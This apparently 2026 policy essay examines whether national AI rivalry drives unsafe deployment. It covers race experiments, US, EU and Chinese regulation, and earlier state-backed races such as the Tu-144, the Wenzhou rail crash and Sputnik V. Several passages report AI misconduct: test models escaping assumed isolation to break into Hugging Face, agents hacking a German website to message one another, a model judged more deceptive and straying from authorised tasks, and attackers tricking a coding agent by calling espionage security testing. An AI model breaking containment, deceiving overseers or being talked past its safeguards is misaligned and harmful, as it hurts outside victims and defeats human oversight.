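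The facilitators found that teams playing China generally coordinated better on safe development, largely because the government could easily nationalise its companies. If that is realistic, close ties between a state and its AI industry could make it easier to impose caution as well as speed. But most players were from Europe or North America and may have been wrong about how Chinese officials behave.

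Facilitated games are weaker evidence than the experiment with volunteers. The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also built some of the race into the rules, under which companies pull ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. No comparison group played without a foreign rival or without state support. The games can reveal possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as an attack by the losing side, but they can't show how likely these are.

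### How to test closure

The volunteers and language models had no state behind them. Nobody subsidised their progress, guaranteed their sales or covered their losses.

A setback in the two-player race also hurts only the player who took the risk. If a disaster hurt everyone, selfish players might be less careful and considerate players more careful. In Han and colleagues' simulations, sharing the harm changes little when the prize is close but encourages unsafe play when the prize is distant.

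The most important gap is that Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk. Every participant had one rival, competed for the same prize and could see what the rival was doing, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been safer without a rival, or with a less hostile one. The structure of competition does matter in simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, where unsafe play becomes much less common when a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, but hardly changes when everyone has four.

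The loser in the human experiment got none of the prize, so enmity was close to 1 and every pair was in effect competing in a closed market. An experimenter could test the effect of closing the market by randomly assigning pairs to this version or an open one. In the open version, the loser would share in the benefits of an open market by receiving 60 units if the winner avoided a setback. Tied players would get 80 each, halfway between the winner's 100 and the loser's 60. In the race between A and B, these payoffs would reduce B's gain from choosing Unsafe in the last round from about 30 units to 11.

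If a higher stake makes people less careful, they should choose Unsafe more often in the closed version. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points would require about 135 players per version if they all chose independently, and more because partners influence each other. A third group could play alone, with the same earnings and risks but a fixed target instead of a rival, to measure the effect of competition itself.

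The same design could test state backing by refunding part of a player's losses after a setback, and secrecy by hiding each player's choices from the other. Secrecy would make players more careful if they mostly copy the unsafe choices they see, but less careful if they assume the worst about a rival they can't observe.

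## Safety rules and release decisions under national rivalry

The players in these experiments had no government backing. Real governments and companies have made decisions about AI safety while the American and Chinese markets were closing. Officials have often given foreign rivalry as a reason, but stated reasons are weak evidence of cause. An official who loosens a rule may talk about China while responding to companies at home, and a company may be hurrying because of a competitor in the same city.

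### The American reversal on safety review

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new order directing officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026).

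Trump described AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". Six months later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* said that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its global lead. The plan criticized Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection to rules that might have followed rather than to a burden the order had already imposed.

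AI companies made similar arguments. In its advice to the government on the plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order restoring government review of powerful models before release, 17 months after he had abolished the earlier arrangement. The order gives the government 30 days for each review, down from 90 in a May draft. PPC Land (2026) quotes a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who attributes the delay in signing to objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Ten days after the order, the government used an export control to stop Anthropic, one of its national champions, from supplying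 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners.

Safety review ended and later returned without any easing of the rivalry with China, so the rivalry can't explain both changes. The models had become much more capable in between. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that this kind of ability reportedly led to the export control. Klare adds that the June order and a national-security memorandum issued four days later both still aimed to speed up the adoption of AI. The administration had kept its goal of leading the world, but it now thought that goal allowed more safety review.

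Safety review can also affect the race between American companies. In August the White House discussed its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. Nolan (2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy, and that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who got a head start.

### Attempts to override state laws

Colorado, California, Utah and Texas have passed laws that govern private companies' use of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a bill that included a ten-year ban on such state regulation. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill.

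Trump tried again to override state AI laws with an order in December 2025. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary* (2026), the order's stated concerns were that differing state laws could be costly to follow, interfere with trade between states and slow innovation. The order also told officials to draft a proposal for Congress. When they published it in March 2026, the White House described itself as "committed to winning the AI race", according to Fortune (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) also links the plan to override state laws to that aim.

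A single national rule would save companies money even if China had no AI industry, so the race is only one of several plausible motives for wanting one. Citing the race has also done little to win votes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed overriding state laws for three years instead of ten. By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws.

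### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and it presented the delay as part of an effort to make European firms more competitive. In April that year it had said that the EU aimed to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence".

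Europe competes with both the United States and China in AI, so the delay is not a response to one hostile state. The delay also left in place the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. It therefore helps companies that sell AI for recruitment or lending more than those racing to build the most advanced models.

China added rules in the same period. Since September 2025 it has required online services to label AI-generated content. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promise to support AI research and monitor AI's risks more closely. China's 2023 measures on generative AI already called for equal attention to "development and security", without mentioning a foreign rival. Rivalry may have shaped Chinese regulation in another way. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's earlier action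 against its internet companies helped push them towards core technologies, including AI.

Most of the Chinese rules concern what models tell the public, and even strict content rules do little to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Still, China has been adding rules while some American politicians call for fewer in order to beat it.

### Whether giving up rules for a lead makes sense

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines whether this sacrifice would make a country more secure, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri argues that it would not, because the case for it depends on three assumptions he rejects: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers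 substantially, and that the lead adds more to security than the lost safeguards take away.

As evidence on leads, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. Later tests also suggest that leads are shrinking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models closing the gap with closed ones in cybersecurity during 2026.

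But even a short lead might matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead" would let the leader use some of that time for safety research at the most dangerous stage. A lead of a few months could also matter more later than it does now. In Gan's illustrative 18-month takeoff, AI makes the second half of its progress in about three months, so a country three months behind would be only halfway through when the leader finished.

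A lead gives a country time for safety work, which is a good reason to want one but a weaker reason to skip safety work to get it. If a country gains two months by cutting tests and later spends two months on safety, it has gained nothing unless the later work is worth more than the skipped tests. That is possible, because researchers might learn more by studying a dangerous model than by preparing for one. The leading country must also be willing to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, and points out that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking before the United States finishes.

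Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up development, because companies hesitate when they don't know what they will be liable for. Most research on the cost of regulation concerns environmental rules. Abiri cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that such rules generally had little effect on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology.

The comparison with car emissions is least convincing for rules that make a developer wait. If open-weight models catch up in three to six months, as Späth reports, a 90-day review would use up between half and all of a closed model's lead, and a 30-day review between a sixth and a third. The developer can keep working on its next model during a review, so it loses sales and reputation more than research time. It would lose much more under a rule that stopped training. Abiri's claim is therefore plausible for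 well-designed rules on release, but evidence from car emissions can't show whether it holds for limits on research.

Abiri is most worried about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation in the near term, help with biological weapons in the medium term, and AI that nobody can control in the long term. He thinks deregulation makes each of these worse. British tests support his concern about cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that, in 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, with one attempt costing about £65.

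Supporters of deregulation can reply that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If attackers can download a capable Chinese model, restricting American models may mainly hurt defenders, who could otherwise use them to find and fix flaws before attackers do. This argument has become stronger as open-weight models have improved.

A country that drops safeguards on its AI models to stay ahead of a rival may end up arming that rival, because foreign attackers use those models too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers got Anthropic's own coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by presenting it as security testing. They succeeded in only a few cases. Better safeguards on American models would have made this campaign harder, whatever rules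 China had.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Under this one-page document, each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity
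- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the safety accord between Trump and six AI companies as a decision to rely on self-regulation after the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and companies need not publish their audit results. In Gan's model, audits alone would not slow the race.

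Keeping audit results secret also limits what the accord can do about rivalry. If a company knew its competitors had passed strict audits, it might feel safer being strict itself, and a foreign government might be reassured too. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could help, although Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Amodei called it only "a start", and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Sacks treated the problem as largely solved and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

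The government's new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October, commissioned a report on AI risks and asked the official Emil Michael to set up an incident-reporting system, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

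Congress is considering stricter measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much further they go.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
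| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties unintentionally, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these is law. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, which suggests the government already has more control over releases than the accord alone would give it. The SAFE AI Act could limit speed as well as require checks, which would fill the main gap Gan finds in the accord. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's example.

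Opposition to such laws is partly commercial. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to discourage AI regulation in the 2026 elections. It reported no new donations in the quarter before the vote, while groups that favour safety rules became major donors. Anthropic, which has long called for regulation, circulated a draft bill that was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, attributes the draft's weakness to the company's business interests and argues that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

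### American companies' decisions to pause, delay and release

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Those commitments applied regardless of what competitors did, so without them Anthropic can continue development because its competitors are continuing. Race models predict this kind of decision, but Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese developers, so the decision is better evidence of competition in general than of national rivalry. It also does not prove that Anthropic went on to do less safety work.

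Nine months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had forced the delay. The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed it had isolated them. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's working systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards without making sure the models were contained, and reject the popular description of the models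 as having "gone rogue".

Another such failure occurred in May, when OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), executives learned of this weeks before it became public in September and kept quiet. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems.

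On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much more capable than its earlier models but harder to monitor. Irwin reports that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Later that month the company shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

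### Chinese developers and Kimi K3

Some Chinese developers have made safety promises similar to those of American companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for dangers. These promises, like the American ones, are voluntary, and outside tests are better evidence about the models the companies release.

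*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the most detailed public test of a recent Chinese model. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two agencies published their results on 23 July.

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to build a working attack and is scored on how far it gets. In the second test, models attempt a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

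| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws with which the model took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated break-in | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins | 1 in 10 attempts | not given | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, but far behind the best American models. Still, its one complete break-in shows that it can sometimes attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own, once someone has given it access. Real networks can be harder targets than the simulated one, which had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

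Kimi K3 attempted attacks during the tests despite its safeguards. This doesn't show that Chinese safeguards are worse than American ones, because the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. People who use an American model through its developer's service are subject to the public version's safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model like Kimi K3 can try to remove its safeguards. The danger from Kimi K3 therefore depends mostly on what it can do.

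TechInformed reports that Moonshot published the weights after the assessment. The company had warned users that Kimi K3 might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, and advised them to set explicit limits on what the model could do. This is sensible advice for a careful business, but an attacker can ignore it.

It is hard to judge whether this was an unsafe deployment, because the agencies measured what the model could do but didn't examine what tests Moonshot had run or whether it would have waited without competition. Moonshot was also trying to catch up with American companies while competing with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the lead among Chinese open-weight models.

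### Was foreign rivalry the cause?

A decision supports the argument that national rivalry leads to unsafe deployment only if the people who made it were responding to a foreign competitor, they reduced safety work, and harm followed that more care could have prevented. The table applies these three tests to the main decisions.

| Decision | Competitor behind it | Effect on safety work | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
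| January 2025 order | Foreign, in the stated reasons | Ended a duty to report tests | None traced to it |
| Attempts to override state laws | China, plus the cost of differing laws | None, since Congress passed no override | None |
| European delay | Foreign firms in general | Postponed rules for high-risk uses | Too early to tell |
| Shorter review in the June 2026 order | None named; companies objected at home | Less than planned, more than before | None traced to it |
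| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Other developers, foreign or domestic | Weaker promise; effect on actual work unknown | None traced to it |
| OpenAI's handling of warnings before July 2026 | None named | Executives reportedly brushed warnings aside | Break-ins at other organisations |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None | More caution | Possibly avoided |
| Anthropic delays training | None | More time for safety | Too early to tell |
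| Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Probably both foreign and domestic | Unknown | Unknown |

No decision clearly passes all three tests. The January 2025 order comes closest on motive and the loss of a safety measure. Its link to harm is weak because a duty to report test results would not by itself have isolated the computers on which OpenAI tested its models, though officials might have asked better questions if they had known about the tests. The government's ability to test models also shrank in early 2025, when it dismissed most of its AI staff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes these dismissals as part of a wider drive to remove recently hired officials, so they are poor evidence of racing.

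OpenAI's break-ins are the clearest case of harm following a lack of care. They happened during testing, not after a public release, so they don't fit the argument about deployment well. They also had victims outside the company, so OpenAI did not bear all the harm from its mistake. But other American companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had similar failures, and these companies compete most directly with one another. The pressure to release models would exist even without China. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an industry with heavy debts and no lasting technical advantages, in which developers keep releasing slightly better models to attract investment.

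In September, Altman put off OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". His explanation also suggests pressure from investors, since it makes much more sense if he expected shareholders to demand faster releases than if he thought the main pressure came from abroad. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who may be just as impatient.

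The expert estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can't separate the two kinds of rivalry either, because the 272 specialists judged competition between developers and between states as a single risk. On average, they put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at 10 percent or less with practical safety measures in place. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

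Within five months of Kimi K3's appearance, OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic postponed training one. This is rough evidence that fear of China does not govern American release decisions, since such fear should have made the companies less willing to wait once Kimi K3 appeared. But neither company gave up much. Kimi K3 was still far behind in the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI had another model ready by November, and the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A Chinese model level with the best American ones would be a much harder test of the companies' willingness to wait.

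## Safety in earlier state-backed technology races

Many of these AI decisions are too recent to judge by their results. In three earlier races, governments backed national products against foreign competition, and the safety records of those products are now largely known. The Soviet Union hurried to fly a supersonic airliner before the West, China built the world's largest high-speed railway in a few years, and Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine after testing it on 76 people.

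### The Tu-144 and Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to jointly build a supersonic airliner, and President Kennedy proposed an American one a year later. According to *Soviets test supersonic airliner*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered his engineers to build one before the West did. A 1963 decree called for a first flight in 1968, and the Tu-144 took off on the last day of that year. NASA puts this about two months before the first flight of the British-French Concorde, whose builders had postponed that flight several times to fix problems and test components.

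The Soviet schedule for the Tu-144 left little time to learn from tests. Engineers modified a fighter to try out the wing design, but the fighter flew too late to influence the prototype, and later Tu-144s needed a completely different wing.

On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris air show, killing its six crew and eight people on the ground. Experts still dispute the cause. The aircraft was making extreme manoeuvres and had stalled, but Vadim Razumikhin, who helped develop it, wrote that the load on the airframe when it broke was below its design limit. If he was right, earlier strength tests might have revealed the weakness. In 1976 a Tu-144 airframe cracked in a laboratory at 70 percent of the load it should have withstood.

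The crash delayed the Soviet programme by four years, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, and Concorde began carrying passengers first.

| | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | December 1968 | March 1969 |
| Flight testing before passenger service | About 2,340 hours | About 5,000 hours |
| First passenger service | November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last passenger service | June 1978 | 2003 |

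The testing figures are uncertain. The Concorde figure comes from the aviation website Plane Historia, which puts the Tu-144's testing at fewer than 800 hours. That total probably leaves out the 1,509 hours of earlier state tests, since it is close to the 835 hours of the final trials alone. Even with the state tests included, the Tu-144 had less than half as much testing as Concorde.

Soviet officials timed the first passenger flight of the Tu-144 supersonic airliner for the sixtieth anniversary of the revolution. The aircraft had more than 226 failures in 102 flights, only 55 of which carried passengers. One of its pilots, Aleksandr Larin, recalled a flight in January 1978 on which seven or eight systems failed before take-off. He said it went ahead because foreign journalists were on board and cancelling would have been embarrassing. His account is the most direct evidence in this case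 that prestige overrode a safety decision, though it is only one man's memory. Passenger service ended a few months later, after a newer version crash-landed on a test flight and killed two people.

The decree and the anniversary are good evidence that a national goal set the schedule. A Soviet aviation expert told CNN that the wish to overcome the West "favored rushing over proper scheduling". The claim that haste led to the deaths in Paris is an inference. Alexander Poukhov, one of the designers, later estimated that the project was 10 to 15 years beyond Soviet capabilities, so a slower programme might have failed too. Western restrictions also kept the designers from buying the electronic engine controls that Concorde used, because military aircraft could use them. Nothing connects this to either crash.

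Rivalry and state money can't be the whole explanation, because Concorde had both and was in service for 24 years before its fatal crash in 2000. The United States dropped out in 1971, when Congress ended funding for the American airliner after objections to its cost and noise, even though both rival prototypes were already flying. In the terms of the race models, enmity was low, because a country without a supersonic airliner lost sales and prestige but was no less secure.

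Foreign airlines lost interest in the Tu-144 after the Paris crash, partly because of its high operating costs, but the closed Soviet market kept it in service. Aeroflot, the state airline, flew it on a domestic route, which required only a Soviet certificate. Even so, Aeroflot was cautious. It scheduled only one flight a week, although it had eight certified aircraft, and the chief designer and two deputy ministers had to approve each departure in person.

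### The Wenzhou collision

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning blew a fuse in signalling equipment near the Chinese city of Wenzhou. Such equipment should be fail-safe, meaning that it shows the track as occupied when it breaks, so that trains stop. This unit instead showed the track as empty.

According to Railway Gazette, the faulty signalling stopped a high-speed train, D3115, and its driver couldn't reach the dispatcher by radio. The dispatcher was handling at least ten trains in the storm. His display showed a clear line, so he sent another train, D301, along it. After more than seven minutes, D3115 started moving, reached a working section of track and reappeared on the display. Dispatchers tried to warn the driver of D301, but less than a minute later D301 ran into the back of D3115, killing 40 people and injuring 172.

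The government's investigators traced the faulty signal to poor development and testing. According to Han (2012), they found that the state-owned institute that designed the equipment had not set up a formal development team or assessed the equipment comprehensively. The Ministry of Railways then allowed it to be installed before it had been tested sufficiently. *Boss Rail* (Osnos, 2012) adds that the developers spent six months on the signal, which passed inspection in 2008, went into use nationwide and won an industry prize.

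Li, Tang and colleagues note in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* that the control unit was nominally at the strictest of the four levels in international standards for safety equipment. The shared standard gave little protection without an independent check that the product met it.

How missing tests led to deaths is much better documented here than for the Tu-144, although railway staff could also have prevented the collision by responding better. The evidence that haste caused the missing tests is reasonably good. Li and colleagues, who used the official report, government documents and interviews with railway experts, conclude that the ministry rushed development to meet or beat its schedule and gave safety a lower priority. An engineer who worked on the railway told Osnos that he couldn't identify a single neglected step because "the whole process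 was compressed, from beginning to end".

It is less clear that foreign rivalry caused the haste. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) describes high-speed rail as a prestige project that once ranked with China's space programme. The railways minister, Liu Zhijun, demanded ever higher trial speeds, and Dialogue Earth's *End of the high-speed myth?* reports that the industry was attempting what Japan and Germany had not dared to do. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), a think tank, argued that China's ambition to take over foreign technologies and deploy them on a mass scale had outpaced its ability to run them safely.

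But Liu also wanted to build before land, labour and materials became more expensive, and the government more than doubled spending on high-speed rail in 2008 to prevent a recession. A country with no foreign rivals could have hurried for the same reasons. Running at top speed didn't cause the crash, since D301 was travelling at only 99 kilometres an hour when it hit the other train.

The railway had few internal critics who could slow it down. The ministry regulated itself, and when Zhao Jian, a professor in Beijing, publicly objected to the pace of construction, Liu told him to keep quiet. After the crash, propaganda officials instructed editors not to question what had happened, and excavators broke up the wreckage within 48 hours. But passengers and witnesses had phones, and people online kept demanding an explanation. In December, three months later than expected, the government published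 an unusually detailed report that blamed 54 people, including Liu, whom it had dismissed before the crash over corruption allegations.

Public anger therefore pushed the government to act on safety, as a regulator might have, but only after people had died. The government reduced train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines while it investigated. Dong's 2012 master's thesis, *Application of CAST and STPA to railroad safety in China*, recommended a separate train safety authority. In 2013 the government abolished the Ministry of Railways and separated regulation from train operations. China has not had another high-speed crash with a comparable death toll.

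### Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had authorised a Covid-19 vaccine from the Gamaleya institute, a state research centre. Developers normally test a vaccine in three phases. The first two check safety and immune response in small groups, and the third compares the vaccine with a placebo in thousands of people. Gamaleya had run two early trials with 38 participants each, and published the results three weeks after Putin's announcement, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*. *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs* records that Gamaleya began the third phase on 7 September.

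A small trial can easily miss a rare danger. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has only about a 7 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 76 people, but would almost certainly appear in a trial of 10,000.

The vaccine later performed well in trials. On 11 November its backers announced an efficacy of 92 percent, and interim results published in February 2021 put it at 91.6 percent. Vaccinated people therefore developed symptomatic Covid-19 about 92 percent less often than those given a placebo. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes that the November announcement came two days after Pfizer and BioNTech reported more than 90 percent efficacy for their vaccine. This timing, the early approval and the lack of a published trial protocol made many scientists sceptical.

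Critics also questioned the data in the *Lancet* paper on the early trials. *Recent Update of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes their concerns about repetitive patterns and possible duplicated results. These concerns make it harder to rely on results from the same institute without access to the underlying data, but they don't show that the vaccine failed to work or, by themselves, refute the later trial.

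Despite the favourable result, Russia's approval is a clear example of unsafe deployment, because the regulator authorised the vaccine before the test that regulators normally require. How much foreign rivalry mattered is uncertain. The vaccine was named after the satellite that the Soviet Union put into orbit in 1957, ahead of the United States, and its backers clearly cared about being early. But a pandemic is a good reason to hurry even without a rival. Britain faced the same emergency and had its own vaccine, from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, but did not authorise it until 30 December, after results from large trials.

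Foreign markets gave Russia reasons both to hurry and to be cautious. Within days of the Russian approval, there were reports of preorders for a billion doses, which meant that many buyers were willing to reward speed. The European Medicines Agency, which approves vaccines for the whole European Union, began a review but never approved Sputnik V. The need for foreign approval limited where Russia could sell the vaccine, but it couldn't stop Russia from using it at home.

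### What carries over to AI

In all three cases, the state both promoted the product and decided whether it was safe. This may have mattered more than closure. Concorde and the Oxford vaccine also had government support, but they had to satisfy regulators who were somewhat independent of the manufacturers. Government shareholdings in AI developers could create the same conflict of interest.

These cases can't show how often state-backed races lead to accidents. They are few, and they are famous largely because something went wrong or seemed likely to. A history that included only accidents would leave out China's nuclear programme. In August 2011 the Carnegie Endowment warned that the programme might repeat the mistakes of China's railways, but China has since built dozens of reactors without a known serious accident. Caution may be part of the reason, since the government had suspended new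 approvals after the Fukushima disaster in Japan that March. A fair comparison would need a list of state-backed races compiled without regard to their outcomes, along with similar technologies that companies developed in open markets.

AI also differs from these technologies in how quickly a fault can spread. Soviet factories completed only 16 Tu-144s, and a cracked wing on one endangered the people on or beneath that aircraft. Every copy of an AI model shares the same weaknesses, so if someone publishes a way round the model's safeguards, people all over the world can use that method the same day.

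How easily a developer can recall an AI model depends on whether it has published the model's weights. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw or repair it faster than any airline could ground a fleet, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in a single evening. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't retrieve the copies. Vaccines fall in between, since a government can stop using the remaining doses but can't take back those it has given.

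Dong studied railway signalling using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures of control and looks for unsafe commands and for sound commands that never take effect. At Wenzhou, sending D301 down the line was an unsafe command, and the warning to its driver was a sound one that came too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same method to AI. By this analysis, an order to recall an open-weight model would be a sound command that never reaches most of the copies.

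The method also involves checking whether whoever controls the system understands its actual state. The dispatcher at Wenzhou wrongly believed the track was empty, much as OpenAI believed in July 2026 that it had isolated the models it was testing.

It is also harder to know when an AI model has had enough testing. Tu-144 engineers knew what load the airframe should bear, so a crack at 70 percent of that load was an obvious failure. A general-purpose model has no single design load, because its developer can't list everything that users will ask it to do. Public pressure may also come later. The crash in Paris happened in front of a crowd, and the one at Wenzhou left wreckage beside a viaduct, but a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company has good reason to hide the break-in.

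## Whether slowing a rival makes development safer

Western export restrictions did not stop the Soviet Tu-144 airliner from flying before Concorde. Supporters of American chip controls expect those controls to work better, and defend them on safety as well as military grounds. They argue that if the United States is far ahead, its developers will have time to test their models properly, and fewer countries will be able to build dangerous ones.

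### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that slowing a rival can make development safer. It warns that if American and Chinese developers are neck and neck, both will feel pressure to release models "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments will hesitate to regulate them. It argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

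Chips are the obvious target for restrictions because China already has plenty of talent, data and energy. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Dario Amodei, quoted in the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, said the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025 made export controls "even more existentially important".

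In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in ways that researchers could study. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique of Amodei's essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Like Leopold Aschenbrenner, Amodei treats the lead as time available for safety work, and export controls extend it.

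Whether having fewer countries in the race makes development safer depends on how careful each one is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If each country that can build a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of releasing one recklessly, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two countries and 41 percent with five.

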